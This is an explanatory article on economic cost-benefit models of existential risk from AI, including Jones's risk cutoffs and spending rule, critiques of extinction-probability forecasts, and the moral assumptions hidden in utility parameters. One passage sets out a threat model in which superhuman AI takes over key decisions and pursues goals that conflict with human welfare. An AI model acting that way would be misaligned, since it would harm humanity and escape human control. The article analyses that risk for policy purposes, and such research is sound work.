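# Criticisms of cost-benefit models of existential risk from AI

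## What do economic models of AI extinction risk calculate?

Economists use cost-benefit models of existential risk from artificial intelligence to put the gains and losses from a decision about AI on one scale and find the option with the highest expected total. The main gain is faster economic growth, because machines that can do research themselves might raise living standards far more quickly than human researchers have. The loss is the chance that such machines become more intelligent than people, pursue goals that conflict with human goals, and kill everyone. Economists began building these models in 2023.

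Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies. Existential risk also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects, for instance because they are ruled by machines they cannot remove. Economists often write "existential risk" in their titles, but the bad outcome in most of their equations is extinction.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, sets out the reasoning most plainly in two papers. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones 2024) examines the conditions under which society should continue or stop developing AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) takes the development of AI as given and examines how much it is worth spending to make AI safer.

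### Lives and money on one scale

In economics, utility is a number that measures how well off someone is. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an option offers a 90% chance of a life worth 10 units and a 10% chance of death, which counts as zero, its expected utility is 9. Someone who maximises expected utility would prefer this gamble to a guaranteed life worth 8, but not to one worth 9.5.

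The models apply this comparison to humanity as a whole. An imagined decision-maker, called a social planner, chooses for everyone. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year, usually giving later years somewhat less weight, and picks the option with the larger expected total.

How much the planner gains from economic growth depends on the curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. At γ = 2, for example, if the first doubling from today's level adds half a unit, the second adds a quarter, the third an eighth, and all possible doublings together add one unit. In slides from November, Jones (2025)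 explains the idea with the example that nobody needs a "4th flat screen TV", while people who already live well are short of years in which to enjoy what they have.

The planner also needs to know how much being alive is worth compared with having more to consume. For this, the models use a figure from safety regulation called the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The VSL would then be $10 million, which is about what US government agencies use.

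Jones turns this into a value for a single year of life. A 40-year-old with 40 years left and a VSL of $10 million has years worth about $250,000 each. Average consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000 in his calibration, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. He writes this ratio v(c), the value of a year of life at consumption level c. In symbols,

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

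where u(c) is the utility of living for a year at consumption c, and u′(c) is the utility that one more unit of consumption would add. Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into money, and dividing by c expresses that money in years of consumption. For any γ of 1 or more, v(c) rises as people get richer, since an extra dollar does less and less for them while a year of life remains a year of life.

Setting v(c) to 6 fixes the utility of being alive relative to being dead. If γ = 2 and today's average consumption is 1, utility is 7 − 1/c. A person alive today then gets 6 a year, a person with infinite consumption gets 7, and a dead person gets 0. Even unlimited consumption from AI would therefore add only one sixth of the utility that a person alive today would lose by dying. Most of the cautious results in these models come from that ratio.

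### Using AI until life becomes too valuable to risk

In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the planner chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. During those years, consumption per person grows at an annual rate g. Jones sets g at 10%, five times the US economy's growth rate over the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Each year of use also carries a hazard, which is the chance that AI causes extinction that year if it has not already done so. After T years, consumption has multiplied by e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−hazard × T).

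Jones simplifies the timing by assuming that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then live at the new level of consumption for ever. "Years of use" is therefore more a measure of how much AI society takes on than of calendar time.

Whether to run the AI for one more year is a question about small changes. Suppose the annual hazard is 1%. Another year puts a 1% chance on losing everything, and since each year of life is worth six years of consumption, the expected loss for every year of life at stake is 1% of 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10% more consumption in each of those years. Ten is more than six, so the planner carries on. But the richer people get, the higher v(c) climbs, while the gain from another year of use stays at 10%. The planner stops at the point where the two sides are equal:

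v(c) = g / annual hazard

Population size and the discount on future years cancel out of the equation because they scale the loss and the gain by the same factor.

With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the right-hand side is 10, so the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life, v(c), rises from six years of consumption to ten. Under log utility, v(c) rises with the logarithm of consumption, so an increase of 4 requires consumption to multiply by e^4, or about 55. This takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving 40 years at a hazard of 1% a year is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. The planner therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a two-in-three chance of 55-fold consumption. For comparison, Jones puts modern American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed nations.

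Utility is 6 without AI and 10 after 40 years of AI use if humanity survives. The chance of survival is 67%, so expected utility with AI is 6.7, about 12% higher than without it. A planner who maximises expected utility would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction for this small gain.

If the annual hazard doubles to 2%, the expected loss from the first year of use rises to 12% of a year's consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain, so the same planner never switches the AI on. The planner's decision changes at a hazard of about 1.7% a year (10% divided by 6). Jones calls both hazard figures "completely made up" and says that any reasonable range of uncertainty about the danger would include both. Under log utility, then, a difference in hazard that nobody claims to be able to measure changes the recommendation from 40 years of use to none.

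The curvature of utility matters just as much. At γ = 2, with the hazard back at 1%, v(c) equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's level. The planner therefore stops after 4.5 years of use, when the accumulated chance of extinction is 4%. At γ = 3 the planner stops after 2.4 years, when consumption is 27% above today's level and the accumulated chance of extinction is 2%.

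### A single gamble

Jones's second model replaces the annual hazard with a one-time risk, a single probability of extinction realised when society adopts AI. His paper uses δ for both quantities, which makes them easy to confuse. An annual hazard of 1% adds up to a one-in-three chance of extinction over 40 years, while a one-time risk of 1% does not grow with time.

The planner now compares two totals. Let U0 be total welfare, over everyone and all future years, if society goes without AI. Let U_AI be total welfare if society adopts AI and survives. Extinction counts as zero, so adopting AI has an expected value of (1 − δ) × U_AI + δ × 0, and the rule is:

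adopt if U0 < (1 − δ) × U_AI

Rearranging gives the risk cutoff, δ* = 1 − U0/U_AI, which is the largest one-time risk at which adopting AI is still worthwhile in the model. The cutoff is useful because Jones can calculate it without estimating the actual risk, δ, and readers can compare it with their own estimates of δ.

The most generous assumption about AI's benefits is a singularity, which in Jones's model means that consumption immediately becomes infinite. The calculation is short when γ = 2. Jones assumes that consumption would grow at 2% a year without AI (g0), that 1% of people die each year (m), and that the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate (ρ − b) is 1%. The effective discount rate, ρ − b + m, is therefore 2% a year, so a constant stream of utility is worth its yearly amount divided by 0.02.

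After a singularity, each year yields the maximum utility of 7, which at a 2% discount rate totals 7/0.02 = 350. Without AI, each year yields 7 minus a shortfall that starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year as the economy grows. With the 2% discount added, the shortfall totals 1/0.04 = 25, which leaves 325. Adopting AI successfully raises the total from 325 to 350, so the cutoff for extinction risk is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

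The general formula, for γ above 1 and an AI that leaves death rates as they are, is:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g0/(ρ − b + m))

With γ = 2 and v = 6, the first factor is 1/7. This would be the whole cutoff in an economy that would not grow without AI, where the choice is between 6 for certain and a chance of 7. The second factor is 1/(1 + 0.02/0.02), or 1/2. It adjusts for ordinary growth, which would also carry people towards the ceiling, but more slowly. Only the part of the gain that growth would not have delivered counts as a benefit of AI. The product of the two factors is 1/14, the same 7.1%. Doubling v to 12 lowers the cutoff to 3.8%, while keeping v at 6 and removing ordinary growth raises it to 14.3%.

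A planner with these values would turn down infinite wealth for everyone, starting today, if it came with an 8% chance of extinction. Jones gives the cutoffs for other cases too, with v(c) at 6 throughout:

| Curvature of utility (γ) | Cutoff if AI raises growth to 10% a year | Cutoff if AI brings infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
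| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At γ = 2, going from very fast growth to infinite consumption moves the cutoff by about two percentage points, because 10% growth already gets people close to the ceiling within a few decades. At γ = 1 or below there is no ceiling, and the cutoff for a singularity is 100%, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses γ above 1. All these cutoffs apply if AI leaves people's lifespans unchanged, and they rise steeply if AI lengthens people's lives.

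### What safety is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* treats the risk as fixed, whereas Jones's paper on spending assumes that money can reduce it. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of around 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in lost economic activity to limit the deaths. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the coming decade is at least as high, which suggests that spending a similar amount could be worthwhile. Jones does not rely on the comparison for long, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. But he keeps its method, treating extinction as a risk of death to people who are alive now and valuing it as a regulator would value any other risk of death.

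If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, a person would pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% chance of death. This is more than a year's income in the United States, where average GDP per person is about $85,000. But GDP is a yearly figure, and the $100,000 protects all of a person's remaining years. Spread over one or two decades, it comes to roughly 5 to 10% of income a year.

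That would be the price of removing the risk entirely. How much society should really spend depends on what the money achieves, and Jones derives a rule for it:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is about 180 years of consumption for an average American, which is $10 million divided by this paper's consumption figure of $56,000. It covers a whole remaining life, whereas v(c) covers one year. Jones uses values he regards as low, 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, and gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%.

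His full model gives larger numbers. In the baseline, AI carries a 1% chance of extinction over ten years without any mitigation. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best spending level falls to 8.3% of GDP if either the starting risk is halved or the VSL is $5 million. These figures give no weight to future generations. If the planner also cares about one future generation the size of the present population, the baseline figure rises to 29.5%.

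Because nobody knows the right parameter values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best spending share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, which is the basis for his headline conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most cases. For the United States, that would be more than $310 billion a year, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2026).

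In the same simulations, optimal spending was exactly zero in 33.1% of runs. Fewer than 2% of runs fell in between, so optimal spending in the model is usually either very large or zero. It is zero when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Lowering the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% is enough to make optimal spending zero. "Most cases" therefore means most combinations within the ranges Jones chose, and someone who thinks the risk is ten times smaller than his baseline would get a different result in most cases.

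### Extinction that comes later

Both of Jones's one-time gambles end in extinction soon or not at all. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for more ways to get there. The title uses a slang term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. They break that probability into four steps: AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task arrives (p1), it takes over the main decisions (p2), and its goals either conflict with human welfare from the start (p3) or fit at first but go wrong later, when nobody can correct them (p4). The total is

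p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

which comes to 19% if every step has a probability of one half. Extinction can come at the moment of takeover, at a fixed later date, or through a hazard that mounts as the economy grows. With their preferred values (γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year after a takeover) the planner accepts a one-time risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%.

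The 0.28% cutoff is far stricter than Jones's 7.1%, even though Growiec and Prettner use a lower curvature, which should make the planner accept more risk. The papers differ in how they set the value of life relative to death. Jones derives it from the VSL, while Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a bare subsistence level of consumption. On their scale, a cutoff of 0.28% means that a world without AI already has 99.7% of the welfare of a world with perfectly safe AI, so the planner has little to gain by taking the risk. Under log utility, their planner accepts an immediate risk of up to 45%, yet would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk. Because log utility has no ceiling, a future with successful AI is so valuable that the planner will take a large risk to reach it and give up most of its consumption to secure it.

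### The objections

Critics have challenged nearly every part of these calculations. Their main objections are these:

- Nobody can estimate the probability of extinction well enough to compare it with a cutoff.
- Parameters that look technical, such as γ and the discount rate, contain moral judgments.
- What people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves cannot price the end of humanity.
- Extinction and prosperity are not the only possible outcomes.
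- No social planner exists, and the companies and governments that do decide are in competition with one another.
- Society does not decide once. It can wait, learn more and change course.
- The models treat AI's benefits and its dangers as a package, when it may be possible to have many of the benefits without the worst of the risk.
- A figure like 7.1% sounds more authoritative than its inputs allow.

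## Can the probability of extinction from AI be estimated well enough to use?

To act on one of Jones's risk cutoffs, a government needs some idea of whether the real risk is above or below it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has a good enough idea. They accept in principle that a one-off event can be given a probability, but say that none of the estimates offered so far comes with a justification that would persuade a sceptic. They see only three ways to justify an estimate: counting past cases, reasoning from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

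### Past cases and theories

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident by counting accidents among similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group of past cases a reference class, and the estimate is only as good as the match between the class and the new case. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents, choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, gives the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could group it with past failed negotiations or with past forced changes of currency.

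The past events proposed as comparisons for AI are much less similar to the event being estimated. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these is evidence about whether anyone can build an AI far more intelligent than humans, or keep control of it. One reader of the essay proposed the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs instead. Disaster looks likely if AI is compared to that conquest and absurd if it is compared to the arrival of search engines, and no data exist on which of the two AI resembles more.

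Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the frequency of large impacts from records of thousands of small ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin global agriculture. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process. AI risk depends on how research advances and how governments respond, and nobody has a reliable theory of either.

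The result of Growiec and Prettner's four-step formula depends on the probabilities put into it. A probability of one half at every step gives a total of 19%, one in ten gives 0.19%, and nine in ten gives 80%. Long chains also make it easy to overlook how one step affects the next. The blogger titotal gives an example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the Republican nomination contest, and therefore a 2% chance of winning it. Trump won, and Silver had probably overlooked how much success at one stage improved the odds at the next. Dependence also matters in the AI model that Grossi (2025) examines in *What are the odds?*, where several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. He argues that, because of how the layers relate to one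 another, someone with no view either way about them should arrive at a higher probability of doom than first appears.

### Judging the forecaster instead

A forecaster who has no past cases or theory to draw on can still point to a track record. Two common measures of a track record are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither score can distinguish a forecaster who judges rare events correctly from one who overestimates their probability.

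In their example, forecasters F and G predict two separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F reports each one exactly. G does too, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that, even one with a one-in-a-million chance. This affects only one event in a hundred, and the expected penalty on those events under the Brier score is about 0.00003, because the errors are small and the score squares them. Averaged over all events, the penalty is about 0.0000003.

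Luck moves the score on a single event by about 0.3. Its effect on an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting G's habit takes about a trillion forecasts. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes errors about rare events more heavily, it takes about a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect a systematic exaggeration of rare risks.

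These numbers are so large partly because F and G predict different events. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect their scores equally wherever they agreed, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. A test made up entirely of rare events could identify someone who greatly overestimates small probabilities with even fewer questions. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events expects three of them to happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were correct, there would be only a 5% chance of that result.

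Exaggeration is therefore measurable, at least for rare events that resolve within a few years. But accuracy about those events may not carry over to AI, and adding more test questions about them would not show whether it does. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because predicting elections well is no evidence of skill at predicting aliens.

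Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also encourages higher estimates, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Anyone unsure whether a probability is 0.01% or 1% does better to lean towards 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that the estimates could also be too low for other reasons, but they set these aside because they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

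### What forecasters estimate

The most elaborate attempt to collect such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 people took part. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and could earn money for persuading others. Because nobody could be paid for correctly forecasting extinction, the organisers rewarded participants on the distant questions for predicting one another's answers.

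The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of AI experts gave between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* puts the 5th percentile of estimates from the tournament's experts and superforecasters at about one in a million and the 95th at 37%.

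*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters argued for months without either group moving the other much. If one group had known something the other did not, the argument should have brought them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute then gathered 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk, and much of their disagreement came from general differences in worldview. An AI expert's 3% and a superforecaster's 0.38% are therefore better read as conclusions from two different outlooks than as two measurements of the same quantity.

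The wording of a question can change people's estimates enormously. When the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, their median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before filling in the X in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to stay close to whatever numbers people have in mind. Asking for a percentage may pull answers up towards 1%, and mentioning lightning deaths may pull them down, so the experiment does not show which answer was nearer the truth. The respondents were members of the public with no training in forecasting, but it would be surprising if experts with almost no relevant data were immune to the effect.

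Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), two of whom were among its organisers, wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk poorly because feedback comes slowly and good short-range proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* provides the first feedback, covering 38 of the 172 questions. AI progress surprised both superforecasters and experts, but it surprised superforecasters more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts had given it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts.

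The superforecasters' underestimation of AI progress does not imply that their extinction estimates are also too low, since AI that improves faster than expected need not be more lethal than expected. Over all 38 questions that can be scored so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk was close to zero. These results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that policymakers should prefer the superforecasters' numbers if they use any.

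The Forecasting Research Institute has since run a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, a far lighter exercise than the tournament. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans across physical and cognitive tasks by 2030.

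Most such catastrophes would leave survivors, so these figures are closer to an upper bound on extinction risk than to an update of the tournament's 3%. The design is still an improvement for cost-benefit analysis, because a planner deciding whether to adopt AI needs to know how much risk it adds. The gap of eight percentage points between the two scenarios is a rough estimate of that added risk.

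### Can AI incidents supply the missing data?

Engineers often estimate the chance of a disaster from its precursors, which are smaller failures that could have grown into it. Records of AI incidents, including those of 2026, can partly serve this purpose by showing what kinds of harm AI systems cause, how quickly people notice, and whether incidents become more common as systems grow more capable. Such records can also eventually be used to check forecasts. In the 2026 survey, for example, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

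An extinction rate is the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that an incident grows until everyone is dead, and the records bear only on the first factor. If investigators had logged 1,000 independent incidents, none of which ended in extinction, the standard statistical upper limit on the chance of extinction per incident would be about 3 in 1,000. At 1,000 incidents a year, the data would then be compatible with anything from no danger at all to a 95% chance of extinction within the year. More incidents would narrow the range, but only for incidents of the kind already on record. The record is also biased, because people can keep one only if extinction has not happened.

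Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones does not solve the problem. titotal tries this with a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The number of deaths per attack follows a power law, meaning that attacks become rarer at a steady rate as they get larger. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion probability of extinction by terrorism over 50 years. titotal advises against taking the number seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and extinction is another seven orders of magnitude beyond them. Across that gap, raising the power law's exponent by one makes the estimate ten million times smaller, and the measured exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period.

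AI has caused far fewer recorded deaths than terrorism, and the systems involved were unlike the ones people fear. Incidents can also change the risk they might be used to estimate. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, extinction risk could fall after a rise in incidents.

### Who owes whom a justification?

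Narayanan and Kapoor argue that weak evidence matters more in government than elsewhere. Companies may bet on hunches and academics may publish them, but a state that limits people's freedom has to give them reasons, and it should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden the people and companies who use such models, even though nobody can demonstrate the danger it is meant to prevent.

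Cost-benefit models cannot represent this objection. The social planner in these models does not have to justify a policy to anyone. If a ban raises total welfare, the planner imposes it, even if the people it burdens have good reason to doubt the probability of extinction used to justify it.

But a government that lets companies build dangerous AI also exposes people to a risk they might reasonably reject. Their grievance is at least as serious as that of a developer who loses access to an open model. If governments must justify burdensome policies, they seem to need some account of the danger whether they restrict AI or permit it, unless there is a reason to treat permitting a risk differently from imposing a rule. Liberal political theory offers such reasons, but they are moral and do not follow from the unreliability of forecasts.

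In a related comment on the essay, a reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident, if the estimates are unreliable, that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader suggested that policies should also help if the risk is high. The objection succeeds against any argument that moves directly from "nobody knows the risk" to "leave AI alone". Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restrictions needs separate evidence about the effects of restrictions, which they promised for a later essay.

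### The case for using numbers anyway

Forecasters have also defended the practice of putting numbers on such risks. A product manager at Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, points out that everyone makes claims about the future, and that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, though a vague one. People who reject a poor numerical estimate may end up relying on a verbal one that is worse.

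Numerical forecasts also let people track how opinion changes. In December 2021, when newspapers were publishing confident but contradictory articles about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, the Metaculus forecast of an invasion was 34%. It had risen to 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This example gives some support to pooled forecasts, but invasions have many precedents and this question was settled within months. If a forecast of extinction from AI changed, people could see that opinion had shifted but not whether it had become more accurate.

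In the same defence, precursors also have a more modest use than producing a rate, which is that they can show where people disagree. Suppose one person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given this a 1% chance, raises their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

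The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand by itself contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, which is ten times the person's starting estimate. This is a reason to state probabilities, because nobody could have caught the error if the person had spoken of moving from "very unlikely" to "unlikely". But the two people could correct every inconsistency in their numbers and still disagree by a factor of 100,000.

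Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that a planner who declines to estimate the risk must still make a decision, and that every decision implies a probability. In Jones's singularity case with γ = 2, a planner who adopts AI acts as if the risk is below 7.1%, and one who refuses acts as if it is above.

The reply is correct about planners who maximise expected utility, but their choice implies only that they treat the risk as above or below 7.1%, and only if the rest of the model is right. The implied probability may also not be well founded. Economists call the lack of a well-founded probability Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and distinguish it from risk. Grossi applies this distinction to estimates of AI doom. Someone who accepts that there is no well-founded probability can still make decisions, but by some rule other than multiplying utilities by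 probabilities.

### Is it enough to know which side of the cutoff we are on?

The most practical reply is break-even analysis, which finds the probability at which a decision would change. Analysts then need to judge only whether the true probability is higher or lower. If every credible estimate lies on the same side, forecasters' disagreements do not affect the decision. Jones's cutoffs are break-even probabilities, so the method applies directly to his model.

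A planner has to adjust the tournament's forecasts before comparing them with Jones's 4.9% cutoff. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, which allows for the possibility that nobody ever builds dangerous AI. Jones's one-time risk is the risk if society adopts it. Someone who gives 3% overall and thinks there is a 50% chance of adoption by 2100 therefore believes that adoption carries a 6% risk, which is above the cutoff even though 3% is below it.

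Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI lacks the kind of baseline climate scientists use. They can describe a world without efforts to cut emissions and measure policies against it. AI companies, however, try to make their systems controllable just to sell them, so a forecast of extinction risk already includes a guess about how much safety work people will do.

The table shows which choice the tournament figures support at different cutoffs, on the generous assumption that they can stand in for the one-time risk. "Split" means that the middle half of a group's estimates includes values on both sides of the cutoff.

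| Cutoff | Median AI expert (3%) | Middle half of AI experts (0.25% to 12%) | Middle half of superforecasters (near 0 to 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28% (Growiec and Prettner, preferred values) | Refuse | Split | Split |
| 1.9% (Jones, γ = 3, 10% growth) | Refuse | Split | Adopt |
| 2.6% (Jones, γ = 3, infinite consumption) | Refuse | Split | Adopt |
| 4.9% (Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth) | Adopt | Split | Adopt |
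| 7.1% (Jones, γ = 2, infinite consumption) | Adopt | Split | Adopt |
| 35% (Jones, γ = 1.01, 10% growth) | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |

Break-even analysis settles some cases. Near log utility, almost everyone in the tournament gave an estimate below the cutoff, and a planner who trusts only superforecasters can adopt AI under all of Jones's settings shown here. But for a planner who takes the AI experts seriously, five of the six cutoffs fall within the range that contains half the experts' estimates, so the decision depends on which estimate the planner uses. Jones's first model is similarly sensitive, with the decision changing between an annual hazard of 1% and one of 2%.

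Jones's spending model has the same problem. If the AI experts' estimates are spread evenly over the years to 2100, the middle half of them run from about 0.03% to 1.5% per decade. That range includes both 0.1%, where the model's best policy is to spend nothing, and 1%, where it is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year.

In the one-time gamble, the expected value of adopting AI falls linearly as the risk rises, so a Bayesian planner who is unsure of the risk can always reach a decision by averaging the credible estimates and comparing the average with the cutoff. But when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, their average depends almost entirely on the highest ones. If nine forecasters say 0.1% and a tenth says 37%, the average is 3.8%. With a cutoff of 2.6%, the planner rejects AI even though nine of the ten forecasters put the risk far below the cutoff.

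In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates warns that means are misleading in this situation and prefers to look at the whole spread of possible risks. That gives a better picture of the uncertainty, but only the mean enters an expected-utility calculation. Switching to the median would not be safe, because it would stay at 0.1% even if the tenth forecaster were certain of extinction. The estimate therefore depends on how much weight the tenth forecaster deserves. The tournament's resolved questions don't help settle that, because accuracy on them was almost unrelated to how worried participants were.

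## Which moral judgments are built into the parameters?

Even if every forecaster agreed on the probability of extinction, a planner would still need a cutoff to compare it with, which forecasting cannot supply. Calculating a cutoff requires deciding how much worse death is than life, whose life sets the standard, and whether a future is better for having more people in it. These are moral decisions, though the models represent them as numbers or symbols.

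### How bad is death?

Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and calls this "a free normalization". He is right for people who already exist, because adding 100 to the utility of every outcome, including death, would not change the planner's choices. But the difference in utility between life and death does affect those choices. When γ is above 1, the standard utility function is negative at every level of consumption, so with death at zero everyone would be better off dead. Jones therefore adds a constant, ū, large enough to give the average American a v(c) of 6. For γ = 2, ū is 7 and the function is 7 − 1/c.

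The function suits average Americans but has strange implications for poor people. Utility falls to zero at a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, and the function gives them negative utility, which implies that they would be better off dead. At a fiftieth of the US average, roughly Jones's figure for the least developed nations, utility is −43 a year. A planner who applied the function to the whole world would count the death of someone at that level as a gain, about seven times as large as the loss from an average American's death.

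The model implies that life below some level of consumption is not worth living, which nobody who uses it believes. This implication comes from fitting a utility curve to one rich country and extending it to lower levels of consumption. The point where the curve crosses zero depends on γ, a parameter that economists choose for other reasons. With v(c) held at 6 for the average American, life stops being worth living at about $100 a year under log utility, $5,700 at γ = 2 and $11,100 at γ = 3. Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by setting the zero point at bare subsistence, but this is also a moral claim, because it implies that a person living at subsistence has nothing to lose by dying.

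### Whose life sets the standard?

The value of 6 describes average Americans. Jones points out that people in the poorest countries, and people on low incomes in the United States, would be more willing to gamble with their lives for a much higher standard of living. His cutoff formula shows how much this matters. These are the cutoffs for infinite consumption at γ = 2:

| Value of a year of life, v(c) | Yearly consumption at which Jones's function gives this value | Risk cutoff |
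|---|---|---|
| 3 | $23,000 | 12.5% |
| 6 | $40,000 | 7.1% |
| 12 | $74,000 | 3.8% |

All three people could live in the same American town. If AI carried a 5% risk of extinction, the first two would want to go ahead and the third would not. But everyone faces the same extinction risk, so the planner has to pick one cutoff. Neither the American average nor a world average is factually wrong, but using the American one would impose a rich country's caution on people who would rather take the chance, and using a world average would expose Americans to a risk they would refuse.

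It is also unclear how much weight to give a willingness to gamble that comes from being poor. The person on $23,000 would accept a 12.5% risk, but only 7.1% if their income rose to $40,000. A planner could therefore remove much of this willingness by redistributing income, but the model doesn't include that option. Jones has a related worry about people at the other end of the scale. He says in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

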